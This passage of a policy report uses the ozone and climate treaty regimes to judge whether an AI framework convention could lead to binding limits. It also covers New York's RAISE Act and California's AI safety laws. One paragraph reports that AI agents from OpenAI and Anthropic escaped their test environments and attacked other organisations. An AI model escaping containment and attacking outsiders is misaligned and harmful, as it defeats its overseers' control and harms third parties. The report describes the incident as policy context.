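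New York's act is more detailed. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its registration portal and that large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must register by 1 January 2027. All frontier developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases, to an office called DIGIT in the state's financial regulator. Large developers must also send DIGIT summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

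According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an incident report under the act contains a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. These reports could reveal a dangerous pattern, but they contain no quantity to which a percentage could apply. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a model. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that they can include this report in a longer document and redact trade secrets or security matters. This makes it hard to compare one company's report with another's.

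The Hiroshima framework has the widest geographical reach because companies from any country can take part. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, runs it with a common questionnaire, which makes the answers easier to compare. But the questions are about how companies manage risk, and participation is voluntary.

To produce a baseline, a treaty would have to require every state that hosts frontier developers to report a quantity in the same unit for the same year. Lack of administrative capacity, the main obstacle for poorer parties to the ozone regime, would matter less here because the largest developers work in the United States and China, but secrecy would matter more. In 1992 a Czechoslovak official told the Montreal Protocol's compliance committee that until recently his country could not gather complete figures on ozone-depleting chemicals because their use by the military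 and in nuclear power was confidential. Governments are likely to be at least as secretive about military computing.

UNEP's 1988 method could fill some of the gaps left by governments that do not report. A secretariat could send each government an estimate of the computing power on its territory and treat the estimate as accepted unless the government corrected it by a deadline. The method works only if the estimates are credible, and a government could easily dispute one based on the public dataset of AI supercomputers discussed earlier, which covers only 10 to 20% of world capacity.

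### Whether reporting leads to limits or replaces them

Supporters of transparency laws often present them as a first step. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, Alex Bores, its Assembly sponsor, said it would set the stage for more disclosure and legislation, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Critics fear that reporting laws let politicians claim to have acted and let companies avoid stricter rules.

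Both sides can find evidence in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a means of shutting models down. SB 53 followed a year later as a compromise that replaced these controls with transparency and reporting requirements. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that it had lost safety and liability provisions.

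In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). He also ordered state agencies to draft stronger rules, including the shutdown requirement he had once vetoed. Under the resulting proposals of 18 November, the state would set safety standards itself, could order an emergency shutdown and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations.

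SB 53's reports do not seem to have caused Newsom's change of mind, although the timing suggests a link. CalMatters attributes the change to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. The law's threshold for reportable incidents is so high that campaigners want it lowered to cover attacks like these. SB 53 contributed more modestly by forcing companies to write safety frameworks, so the governor could ask for independent checks on existing documents.

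Negotiators had a similar argument in the climate talks of 1991 and 1992. Bodansky and Diringer describe how some governments favoured "pledge and review" over binding targets. Each country would report on its own programme and submit to review. The convention adopted much of that system, but Article 4 also required the first conference of the parties to review whether the industrialised countries' commitments were adequate. The conference met in 1995, only about six months after the first national reports had fallen due, and launched the talks that led to Kyoto. Since so little reporting had taken place by then, the scheduled review seems to have been a more important cause of those talks than the reports. After the Copenhagen summit of 2009, governments returned to something close to pledge and review, again using reporting in place of new binding targets.

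An AI convention should therefore attach a deadline to the reporting duty. For example, it could require the conference of the parties to decide by its second or third meeting whether reporting is still enough and, if not, to open talks on a limit. Governments would not have to agree to a limit, but they would have to answer publicly. In New York's milder version, DIGIT must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, but the legislature can ignore those recommendations.

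## Ozone: from no limits in 1985 to a phase-out

Supporters of framework conventions usually cite the ozone regime as their best example, because states went from a convention without limits in March 1985 to an agreed phase-out of CFCs in 1990. Scholars still disagree about how much the convention contributed to the phase-out.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them useful in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. They eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the surface from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation.

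### Two rival limits

In 1981, UNEP's governing council asked for a framework convention, but several governments wanted a binding limit on CFCs at the same time. Finland, Norway and Sweden drafted one as an annex, which negotiators later turned into a draft protocol. A working group met seven times between January 1982 and January 1985. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) shows that the group had two competing texts by its last meeting.

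The Toronto Group, made up of Canada, the United States, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, concentrated on spray cans. Its text let each country choose one of four options:

- cut CFC use in aerosols by 80% within four years, measured from the country's peak year;
- ban all but essential aerosol uses within four years;
- cut aerosol use by 70% within four years and also freeze production capacity;
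- cut all CFC use by 20% within four years.

The European Community wanted to bar every country from increasing its capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs, and to require each to cut its use of them in aerosols by at least 30% from the 1976 level within two years.

Each side proposed global rules that roughly matched what it already did at home. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had restricted most CFC sprays in the 1970s, and the Community had adopted its capacity cap and its 30% cut in 1980. Either text would have required little change from its sponsors and much more from the other camp. The US expert openly presented rewarding governments for past action as an advantage of his group's text.

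Both sides had sound objections. The US expert argued that the cap was so far above actual production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect. A country whose plants ran at two thirds of capacity could have raised its output by half without breaking the rule. The Community's expert replied that an aerosol ban would do nothing about growth in other uses. Figures that UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, gave at the Vienna conference supported him. According to UNEP's *Facing a Distant Threat*, aerosol use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had fallen by 51% since 1976, while other uses had risen by 36%.

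The two camps also relied on different science. Canada's expert warned that losing even 2.5% of the ozone layer could cause five million more cases of skin cancer a year. An observer from the European chemical industry presented model calculations in which the threat was distant even if CFC use grew significantly. In those calculations, adding an aerosol ban to a capacity cap made almost no difference. The working group could not choose between the texts and sent both to Vienna.

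### What Vienna adopted instead

Thirty-six states took part in the conference of 18 to 22 March 1985. The working group had recommended that they set aside time to finish the protocol, but neither camp gave way, and the conference adopted the convention without the protocol.

The Vienna Convention's text, as reprinted in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985), requires little of the countries that made CFCs. Article 2 requires parties to control activities on their territory only if those activities are found to have, or to be likely to have, adverse effects through changes to the ozone layer. An annex on research lists CFCs among substances that might affect ozone, along with carbon dioxide, methane and water vapour. The list's heading states that the order implies no priority.

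The conference also adopted a separate resolution on a CFC protocol, which was not part of the treaty and bound nobody. It gave negotiators four things that the convention did not:

- a new working group, to draft controls on the "production, emissions and use" of CFCs, a phrase wide enough for either camp's approach;
- a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls;
- an instruction to take account of a scientific assessment that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) was preparing;
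- authority for Tolba to call a diplomatic conference, "if possible in 1987".

The resolution also urged states to control their CFC emissions as far as practicable in the meantime. None of this had to wait for the convention to enter into force, which took another three and a half years. The Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* records that Canada was the first country to ratify, in June 1986. If the talks had needed a working conference of the parties, they could not have begun before late 1988.

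Japan put on record its view that a decision on whether to continue the talks should await further scientific work, and that each country should decide for itself how to control its emissions. But it did not block the resolution, and the Europeans accepted it. Six days after the conference, a British minister, William Waldegrave, told Parliament that states had agreed to keep working on a protocol (Hansard, 1985).

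### The thirty months to Montreal

In May 1985, two months after the conference, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". The paper suggested chlorine as the cause, but scientists also considered air currents and the solar cycle, and did not settle the question until after the Montreal conference.

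The WMO assessment, which NASA coordinated with WMO, UNEP and other agencies, appeared in early 1986. About 150 scientists from several countries contributed. It reported that atmospheric concentrations of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had nearly doubled in ten years. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), by the chief US negotiator Richard Benedick, the assessment's main projection was that the world would lose about 9% of its ozone on average by the second half of the twenty-first century if emissions continued at the 1980 rate. Emissions were already rising again when the assessment appeared. Tolba had told the working group that production of the two chemicals grew by about 7% in 1983.

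The workshop that the resolution had requested took place in two parts in 1986. Experts met in Rome in May to discuss production and demand, and in Leesburg, Virginia, in September to compare forms of control. Benedick regarded the Leesburg meeting as a turning point because the experts did not have to defend a national text.

American companies also faced the possibility of domestic limits. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs under the Clean Air Act. The settlement required the EPA to propose a decision on new rules by May 1987, the year of the planned treaty conference, and to make it final by November. In early 1987 senators introduced bills that would have cut American CFC use and restricted imports from countries that did not do the same.

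In September 1986, DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced its support for an international limit on CFC emissions. It had previously opposed further regulation and had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980. Shortly before the announcement, an alliance of American producers and users had endorsed a limit on growth. DuPont said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, since they would cost more than CFCs. An international rule also suited American producers better than a national one, which would have bound them but not their foreign competitors.

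DuPont had not yet accepted a phase-out or even deep cuts. In March 1988, days after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern latitudes, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Formal talks opened in Geneva in December 1986. The new working group elected as its chairman Winfried Lang of Austria, who had presided over the Vienna conference. UNEP's record of the session lists the Natural Resources Defense Council among the observers. The United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%. The Community would at first accept little more than a freeze.

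After the second session, in February 1987, Lang noted that delegations had become more willing to consider cuts, according to UNEP's record of the third session. Tolba was more worried, because scientists had appeared divided at the second session. In April, modellers from several countries compared their results at Würzburg in West Germany and found that they largely agreed, which removed an argument for waiting.

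The US position nearly collapsed that spring. Some members of the Reagan administration objected to the proposed cuts, and the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, was reported to favour hats, sunglasses and sunscreen over regulation. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a strong treaty, and President Reagan approved the negotiators' position in June. The United States did press for a treaty, but its support was still uncertain three months before Montreal.

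### The bargain of September 1987

Negotiators settled on a 50% cut, about halfway between the American and European positions. They also had to decide what the cut would apply to. The Community preferred to limit production, but importing countries objected that this would make them dependent on existing producers, who could supply their own customers first. The protocol limits both production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100,000 tonnes, imports 5,000 and exports 30,000 consumes 75,000.

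The limits apply to the five CFCs as a group, each weighted by how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes. A country can therefore keep using one chemical if it cuts back further on another. This helped Japan, whose electronics industry depended on CFC-113 to clean components.

The original schedule took 1986 as its baseline:

| Start date | Limit |
|---|---|
| July 1989 | CFC consumption no higher than in 1986 |
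| 1992 | Consumption of halons, used in fire extinguishers, no higher than in 1986 |
| July 1993 | CFC consumption 20% below 1986 |
| July 1998 | CFC consumption 50% below 1986 |

The protocol let countries produce slightly more than these levels to supply developing countries. The ten-year grace period for developing countries covered only those that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. The Soviet Union obtained a clause that let it finish factories already under construction. The Community could meet the consumption limits jointly, so a member state could exceed its share if others stayed below theirs. Twenty-four states and the Community signed on 16 September 1987.

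The final text combined elements of each of the rival 1985 drafts. It covered total supply instead of a single use, as the Community had proposed, and required early cuts, as the Toronto Group had wanted. The 20% step for all CFCs resembles the group's fourth option. The two-year delay led to a better limit than either camp had offered in Vienna. Delay is not always as harmful as it appears, though CFC production kept growing during those two years.

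### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

The parties never applied the 1987 schedule in full. Within weeks of the Montreal conference, scientists who had flown instruments into the ozone hole reported strong evidence that chlorine caused it. The northern ozone losses reported in March 1988 made the problem more urgent, and in March 1989 the Community's members called for a complete phase-out by the end of the century.

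The parties adjusted and amended the protocol in London in 1990. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* lists four later meetings, up to 2016, at which they did so again.

| Meeting | CFCs in industrialised countries | Main chemicals added |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut from mid-1998 | Five CFCs, three halons |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform |
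| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | HCFCs, methyl bromide |
| Montreal, 1997 | Unchanged | None, but parties must license trade |
| Beijing, 1999 | Unchanged | Bromochloromethane |
| Kigali, 2016 | Unchanged | HFCs |

Developing countries had until 2010 to end their CFC consumption. HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs, also damage ozone, though less. In 2007 the parties brought the HCFC phase-out forward by about ten years.

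HFCs, which replaced both, do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment reduces their use in stages without ending it. India and China had argued for years that HFCs belonged in the climate talks. Supporters of the amendment replied that the ozone treaties had created the market for HFCs, so the consequences should be dealt with under those treaties. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the 2022 scientific assessment estimated the amendment would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

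The head of the Ozone Secretariat told the parties at their annual meeting that they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances by November 2026. The ozone layer responds slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. If current policies continue, ozone is projected to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 assessment, as reported in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. That is the latest full assessment, and the next is due at the end of 2026.

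The hole still varies with the weather. In 2026 it was the largest in a decade, and US government scientists blamed an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around the pole. One of them estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine levels had been as high as in 2000, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

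The protocol's limits exempt chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Emissions of these chemicals are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery, according to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). Scientists also detect more HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacture, in the air than countries' reported emissions would explain. The parties discussed this gap, but their decision only encouraged countries to share data and asked for more analysis.

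### The four questions applied

The regime passes on all four questions, although the convention by itself fails the first.

1. **Adoption.** States adopted mandatory numbers in the Montreal Protocol two and a half years after the convention.
2. **Entry into force.** The protocol took effect on schedule in January 1989.
3. **Coverage.** The first ratifiers already covered most of world consumption. China and India used few CFCs per person but planned to use far more, and they joined only in 1991 and 1992, after the London meeting had agreed to create a fund for developing countries. Every state has since ratified.
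4. **Tightening.** The parties turned a 50% cut into a phase-out within five years and later extended the limits to the substitutes.

### What caused the protocol

The paper on the ozone hole came out two months after states had adopted the Vienna Convention, so it could have influenced only the Montreal Protocol. A popular version of the story gets this order wrong. For example, a United Nations handbook (2018) describes the early CFC research and the discovery of the hole, then states that "these discoveries catalyzed the global community" to agree on both treaties.

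Even that influence is disputed. Benedick writes that the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the most detailed history of the regime, also considers the hole's effect overrated and gives much more weight to the 1986 assessment. In his account, earlier talks failed partly because each side could cite its own experts, and the assessment then established authoritatively that continued growth in CFCs would cause serious ozone losses. The January 1985 exchange between Canada's expert and the European chemical industry fits his description of the earlier talks well.

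Karen Litfin disagrees in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argues that the hole made precaution seem reasonable, even to officials who had agreed not to discuss the hole. Her claim is hard to test because negotiating records rarely show an influence that nobody mentioned. But the two explanations are compatible. The assessment gave negotiators a reason to limit growth, and the hole could have made them less willing to wait for certainty.

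Other scholars point to national and commercial interests as the cause. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), explain DuPont's change of position as a business strategy, since a worldwide limit would move customers from a cheap product that many firms made to more expensive substitutes that few could develop. Some European officials suspected at the time that American companies had substitutes ready. Benedick rejects this, and the companies spent little on research in the early 1980s, which supports his view. DuPont probably expected to do well under a global limit, but it changed its position only when a domestic limit had become likely.

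James Murdoch and Todd Sandler make the most direct challenge to the treaty's importance in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997). They examined countries' cuts in CFC emissions before the protocol's limits applied, and found that they matched what each country would have chosen in its own interest. In their view, the protocol may have largely formalized cuts that governments were already prepared to make.

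Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because governments and companies had known since 1985 that talks were coming and since 1987 what the limits would be. Some of the early cuts may have been preparation for the treaty. Voluntary action also cannot easily explain the later phase-out, which went well beyond anything governments were doing on their own in the 1980s. The argument is still plausible as an account of the first, modest limits.

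None of these explanations gives the convention a leading role, and the timing supports them. The convention was not yet in force when the protocol was negotiated, so its conference of the parties and reporting duties cannot have contributed. Largely the same governments had also negotiated under UNEP for three years without agreeing on a limit. They agreed on one after less than ten months of formal talks, once the assessment had appeared and American regulation had become likely. The forum was the same in both periods, so it cannot explain the difference.

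The resolution has a stronger claim to have helped produce the protocol. It provided for workshops, set a target year, and created a working group that could start before any country had ratified the convention. Partly by luck, the EPA's court deadline fell in the same year, so the threat of American regulation was strongest when a global agreement was within reach. Without a forum for negotiation, the same pressure might have produced American limits and import restrictions without bringing Europe and Japan into an agreement. But UNEP's governing council could probably have called such talks without a convention, as it had in 1981 and later did for mercury. Vienna most likely brought the protocol forward, perhaps by a year or two, and led more countries to join it.

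Bodansky and Diringer associate later protocols with growing certainty and political will, which in the ozone case came mostly from outside the treaty. Drafters of an AI convention who want to copy the useful part of the Vienna Convention should therefore adopt a resolution alongside the convention that opens talks immediately, without waiting for ratifications, and sets a target year.

By January 1985, both camps in the ozone negotiations had proposed binding numerical limits, but they disagreed about which activity to limit and how soon. The Vienna Convention postponed the choice between their proposals. If the main AI states do not accept that there should be any limit, a framework convention on AI would postpone a much deeper disagreement, and the thirty months between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol would be a poor guide to how long that disagreement might last.

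## Climate: binding numbers that came and then shrank

The climate regime followed the textbook sequence more closely than the ozone regime did. Its convention entered into force, and its conference of the parties then opened talks that produced a protocol with binding numerical limits in 1997. But fewer large emitters accepted limits in the second round than in the first, and since the end of 2020 no UN climate treaty has set a binding limit on any country's emissions.

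### The aim of 1992

The objective of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". Negotiators left that level undefined. They required every party to compile emission inventories and gave further duties to those listed in Annex I. The annex listed 35 industrialised states (the 24 then in the OECD and eleven from the former Soviet bloc) and the European Economic Community. All other parties, including China and Singapore, had only general duties.

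The Community had wanted a binding commitment to hold carbon dioxide emissions at the 1990 level by 2000. President George H. W. Bush's administration refused because of the cost and the uncertain science, and Bush did not confirm that he would attend the signing summit in Rio de Janeiro until negotiators had dropped the commitment. The compromise split the target between two paragraphs of Article 4. One refers to returning to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade without saying which levels, and the other gives the aim of returning to 1990 levels without a date. A government could therefore deny having promised to return to its 1990 level by 2000. US emissions in 2000 were about 14% above the 1990 level.

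The US Senate approved the convention in this weak form in 1992 with no votes against it, according to the Spanish news site OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. But the Senate's foreign relations committee put on record that any later agreement on targets and timetables would have to come back to the Senate.

### Berlin, Washington and Kyoto

In 1995, the first conference of the parties, in Berlin, concluded that the aim was inadequate. It adopted the Berlin Mandate, which called for binding targets for Annex I countries by 1997 and ruled out new commitments for developing countries. The developing countries had made this exemption a condition of opening the talks, arguing that the industrialised countries had caused most of the problem and that, under the convention itself, these countries were supposed to take the lead.

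The US Senate objected to the exemption. In July 1997, five months before the talks were due to end in Kyoto, it passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The resolution said that the United States should not sign any protocol that did either of two things:

- set new limits for Annex I countries without also setting specific, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period;
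- caused serious harm to the US economy.

The resolution did not bind the president, but ratification needs two thirds of the Senate. That means 34 senators can block a treaty, and 95 had just voted for the resolution's conditions. No text could satisfy both the Berlin Mandate and the Senate's first condition. American negotiators went to Kyoto anyway and accepted a 7% cut. They also supported an article that would have let developing countries take on targets voluntarily, but China, India and others had it removed.

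Negotiators had no formula for dividing the cuts. In 1995 they had asked the UNFCCC secretariat to review other treaties, and in May 1996 it reported that it had found none that based national limits directly on population or the size of the economy. Governments therefore bargained over each country's figure. Together the targets came to about 5% below 1990 emissions.

| Party | Target for 2008–2012, against 1990 | Target for 2013–2020, against 1990 | What happened |
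|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −8% | −20% | Accepted both |
| United States | −7% | None | Never ratified |
| Japan | −6% | None | Refused a second target |
| Canada | −6% | None | Withdrew in 2012 |
| Russia | 0% | None | Refused a second target |
| Australia | +8% | −0.5% | Ratified late, in 2007 |
| China and India | None | None | Not in Annex I |

Kyoto turned each percentage into a five-year budget. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a 6% cut could emit 94 million tonnes a year on average, or 470 million tonnes from 2008 to 2012. If it exceeded its budget, it could buy unused allowances from another country or credits from projects in developing countries. The 1990 baseline favored Russia, whose emissions fell by more than a third in the 1990s as the Soviet economy collapsed. Russia could meet its target without doing anything and still have a large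 surplus to sell.

### How the coverage shrank

President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it. He objected that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and that it would seriously harm the US economy. These objections matched the two conditions of the Byrd–Hagel resolution. The protocol took effect without the United States in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption, once Russia's ratification met the requirements for entry into force.

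Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) that all 36 countries that took part to the end complied, although nine emitted more than their budgets and had to buy allowances or credits. Those 36 countries produced only about 24% of world emissions in 2010.

Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol, and its withdrawal took effect sixteen days before the first period ended. Its emissions in 2010 were about 17% above the 1990 level, and its environment minister said that buying enough credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Kyoto's penalty for exceeding a budget was to deduct the excess, plus 30%, from the country's allowance for the next period. But a country without a second target had no next allowance to deduct from, and any party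 could leave at a year's notice.

The protocol also deferred some of its limits, leaving the second set of targets to a later amendment. No government could receive a new target without its written consent. Japan and Russia refused new targets, according to E-International Relations' *From Rio to Paris*. Japan argued that a treaty binding neither China nor the United States could not solve the problem. China was by then the world's largest emitter.

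In December 2012 the remaining countries, which produced roughly 15% of world emissions, adopted the Doha Amendment. It set an average cut of 18% from 1990 levels for 2013 to 2020. The amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of the protocol's parties, or 144 governments, most of which had no target and little reason to hurry. The 144th accepted it in October 2020, and it took effect on 31 December 2020, so the targets had no force under the treaty until the last day of the eight-year period. The delay had little effect on emissions because the EU had already written its 20% cut into its own law.

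### The change of design in Paris

Most governments had expected the 2009 Copenhagen summit to produce a binding successor to Kyoto. According to Bodansky and Diringer, it instead produced a political accord that the conference of the parties never formally adopted. Countries could list their own pledges under the accord, and both China and the United States did. Two years later, in Durban, the conference opened talks on an agreement "applicable to all Parties" and stopped using the Berlin Mandate's division as a basis for negotiation.

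In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments set a shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and pursuing 1.5°C. Each state then chooses its own number, called a nationally determined contribution. The drafters placed the binding duties around these numbers:

- Each party *shall* prepare and submit a contribution, and must submit a new one every five years.
- It *shall* report its emissions and its progress.
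- It *shall* pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" its contribution.

A country that follows these rules does not break the agreement by missing its number. The committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone.

American law shaped this design. President Obama intended to join without a Senate vote, which was legally safer if the agreement contained no new binding emission limits. On the last day of the summit, US officials noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. They would not accept the word, and the secretariat changed it to "should" as a technical correction.

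The agreement entered into force less than eleven months after it was adopted. This required 55 parties with at least 55% of world emissions to join, and China and the United States joined together in September 2016. But a US president can join such an agreement without anyone else's approval, and a later president can withdraw the same way.

### The Court's reading of national targets

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on states' climate duties. The UN General Assembly had asked for it after a campaign by Vanuatu. The Court rejected the argument, made by several large emitters, that each government alone could decide the content of its national contribution.

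The Court held that submitting and renewing a contribution is an obligation of result, so a state that submits nothing is in breach. Reaching the number is an obligation of conduct, meaning that the state must make a serious effort with measures reasonably capable of achieving it. The Court also held that each contribution must represent the state's highest possible ambition, and that the contributions together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A government that files a trivial target could therefore break the agreement even if it meets that target.

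Two other findings are relevant to deferred limits. Under customary law, states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. And a country's status as developed or developing depends on its current circumstances, so it can change.

The opinion strengthens the duties behind the national numbers but does not make the numbers binding. It gives no formula for a country's fair share, so a court would have to judge "highest possible ambition" case by case. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Its practical effect will probably come through national courts, where campaigners can use it against their own governments.

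### Emissions and membership in late 2026

UNEP's annual report compares countries' pledges with what the Paris goal requires. In the 2026 edition, published on 21 October, UNEP concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. It therefore measured the gap against a path on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The figures below come from UNEP's summary, as reprinted on the climate blog Desdemona Despair (*UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026).

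| Change in world emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully carry out their new pledges | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | −18% | −45% |

World emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This was slightly lower than in 2024, but Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) notes that the estimate is too uncertain to show whether emissions rose or fell. Even if countries fulfilled all their pledges, including those conditional on outside help, emissions in 2035 would exceed the 1.5°C path by 16 billion tonnes and the 2°C path by 6 billion.

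Warming would reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fully met their pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If countries also met their net-zero targets, warming would be about 2.1°C. A year earlier, UNEP had expected 2.3–2.5°C with the pledges, according to the abstract on the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* page. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) reports that UNEP attributes the worse outlook to the US withdrawal from Paris and to revised figures for past emissions.

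Many governments have not met even their duty to renew their pledges. New contributions for 2035 were due in early 2025, but by September only 60 countries, with 63% of world emissions, had submitted or announced one, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). A year later, about a third of countries had still not submitted one.

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, a year after the UN received its notice, according to Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). It has also given notice that it will leave the 1992 convention, effective 27 February 2027 according to OKDIARIO. No other country has left the convention. The administration decided not to attend the November 2026 climate summit in Türkiye, according to NPR's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026). Eighteen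 members of the House of Representatives went to argue for renewed cooperation, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) noted that their visit did not change the US position.

The convention still obliges the United States to report its emissions until February 2027. But the Environmental Protection Agency has withheld the national data from the UN for the first time, according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026). Leaving the convention would make it harder to rejoin the Paris Agreement, which is open only to parties to the convention. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention by relying on the Senate's 1992 vote.

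### The four questions applied to Kyoto and Paris

| Question | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did states adopt a binding number? | Yes, more than five years after the convention | No. Each state must submit a number but need not achieve it |
| Did it enter into force? | Yes, in 2005. The second set took effect on its last day | The agreement did, in 2016, but without a binding number |
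| Did it bind the largest producers? | No. The United States stayed out and China had no target | No. China has a pledge, and the United States has left |
| Did states tighten it later? | Yes for those that stayed, until the numbers lapsed after 2020 | Many pledges have become stricter, but none is binding |

Kyoto passes the first two questions but fails the third, and that failure did the most damage. Its limits worked reasonably well in the countries they covered, but those countries produced a small and falling share of world emissions. Paris fails the first question, as the 1992 convention did, although its duties to report and renew are much firmer than the convention's vague aim.

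### Whether the framework failed

Critics of the climate regime blame the convention's division of duties. Annex I lists countries by name, and a country can be added only with its approval. South Korea and Singapore grew rich without acquiring a target. The Berlin Mandate excluded China from the talks, whose emissions went on to overtake those of the United States. The US Senate used the exclusion as a reason to refuse, and Japan later did much the same.

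The ozone regime shows that the climate regime's trouble lay in how governments divided developed from developing countries. The Montreal Protocol's grace period for developing countries had an end date, and a country could lose it sooner if its consumption rose. An AI convention that listed the states with frontier developers by name would risk repeating the climate regime's mistake, because a state that caught up later could refuse to join the list.

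The division only partly explains Kyoto's failure. Canada had accepted its target and left because of the cost. Without the exemption, developing countries might have blocked the Berlin talks, where a decision needed consensus. E-International Relations instead attributes the failure to demanding targets imposed from above. That is hard to reconcile with the negotiations, in which each government bargained over its own target and Russia obtained one that required no cut in emissions.

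Defenders of the regime reply that it kept governments talking until policies and technology improved. UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering warming projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). UNEP's estimate of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in its 2024 report to 2.8°C in 2025, though 0.1°C of that drop came from changes in method. Since Paris, renewable capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected, and solar power seven times faster, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). UNEP also reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions.

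It is difficult to say how much of this the treaties caused. Solar panels became cheap largely because of Chinese manufacturing and German subsidies that began in 2000, neither of which depended on a binding international limit. The evidence for Kyoto's own effect is more direct. *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success* (Maamoun, 2019) estimated that the protocol lowered participating countries' emissions by about 7% compared with what they would otherwise have been. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) found a similar domestic cut, but the reduction disappeared when it counted the emissions embodied in imported goods, which suggests that some production had moved to countries without targets.

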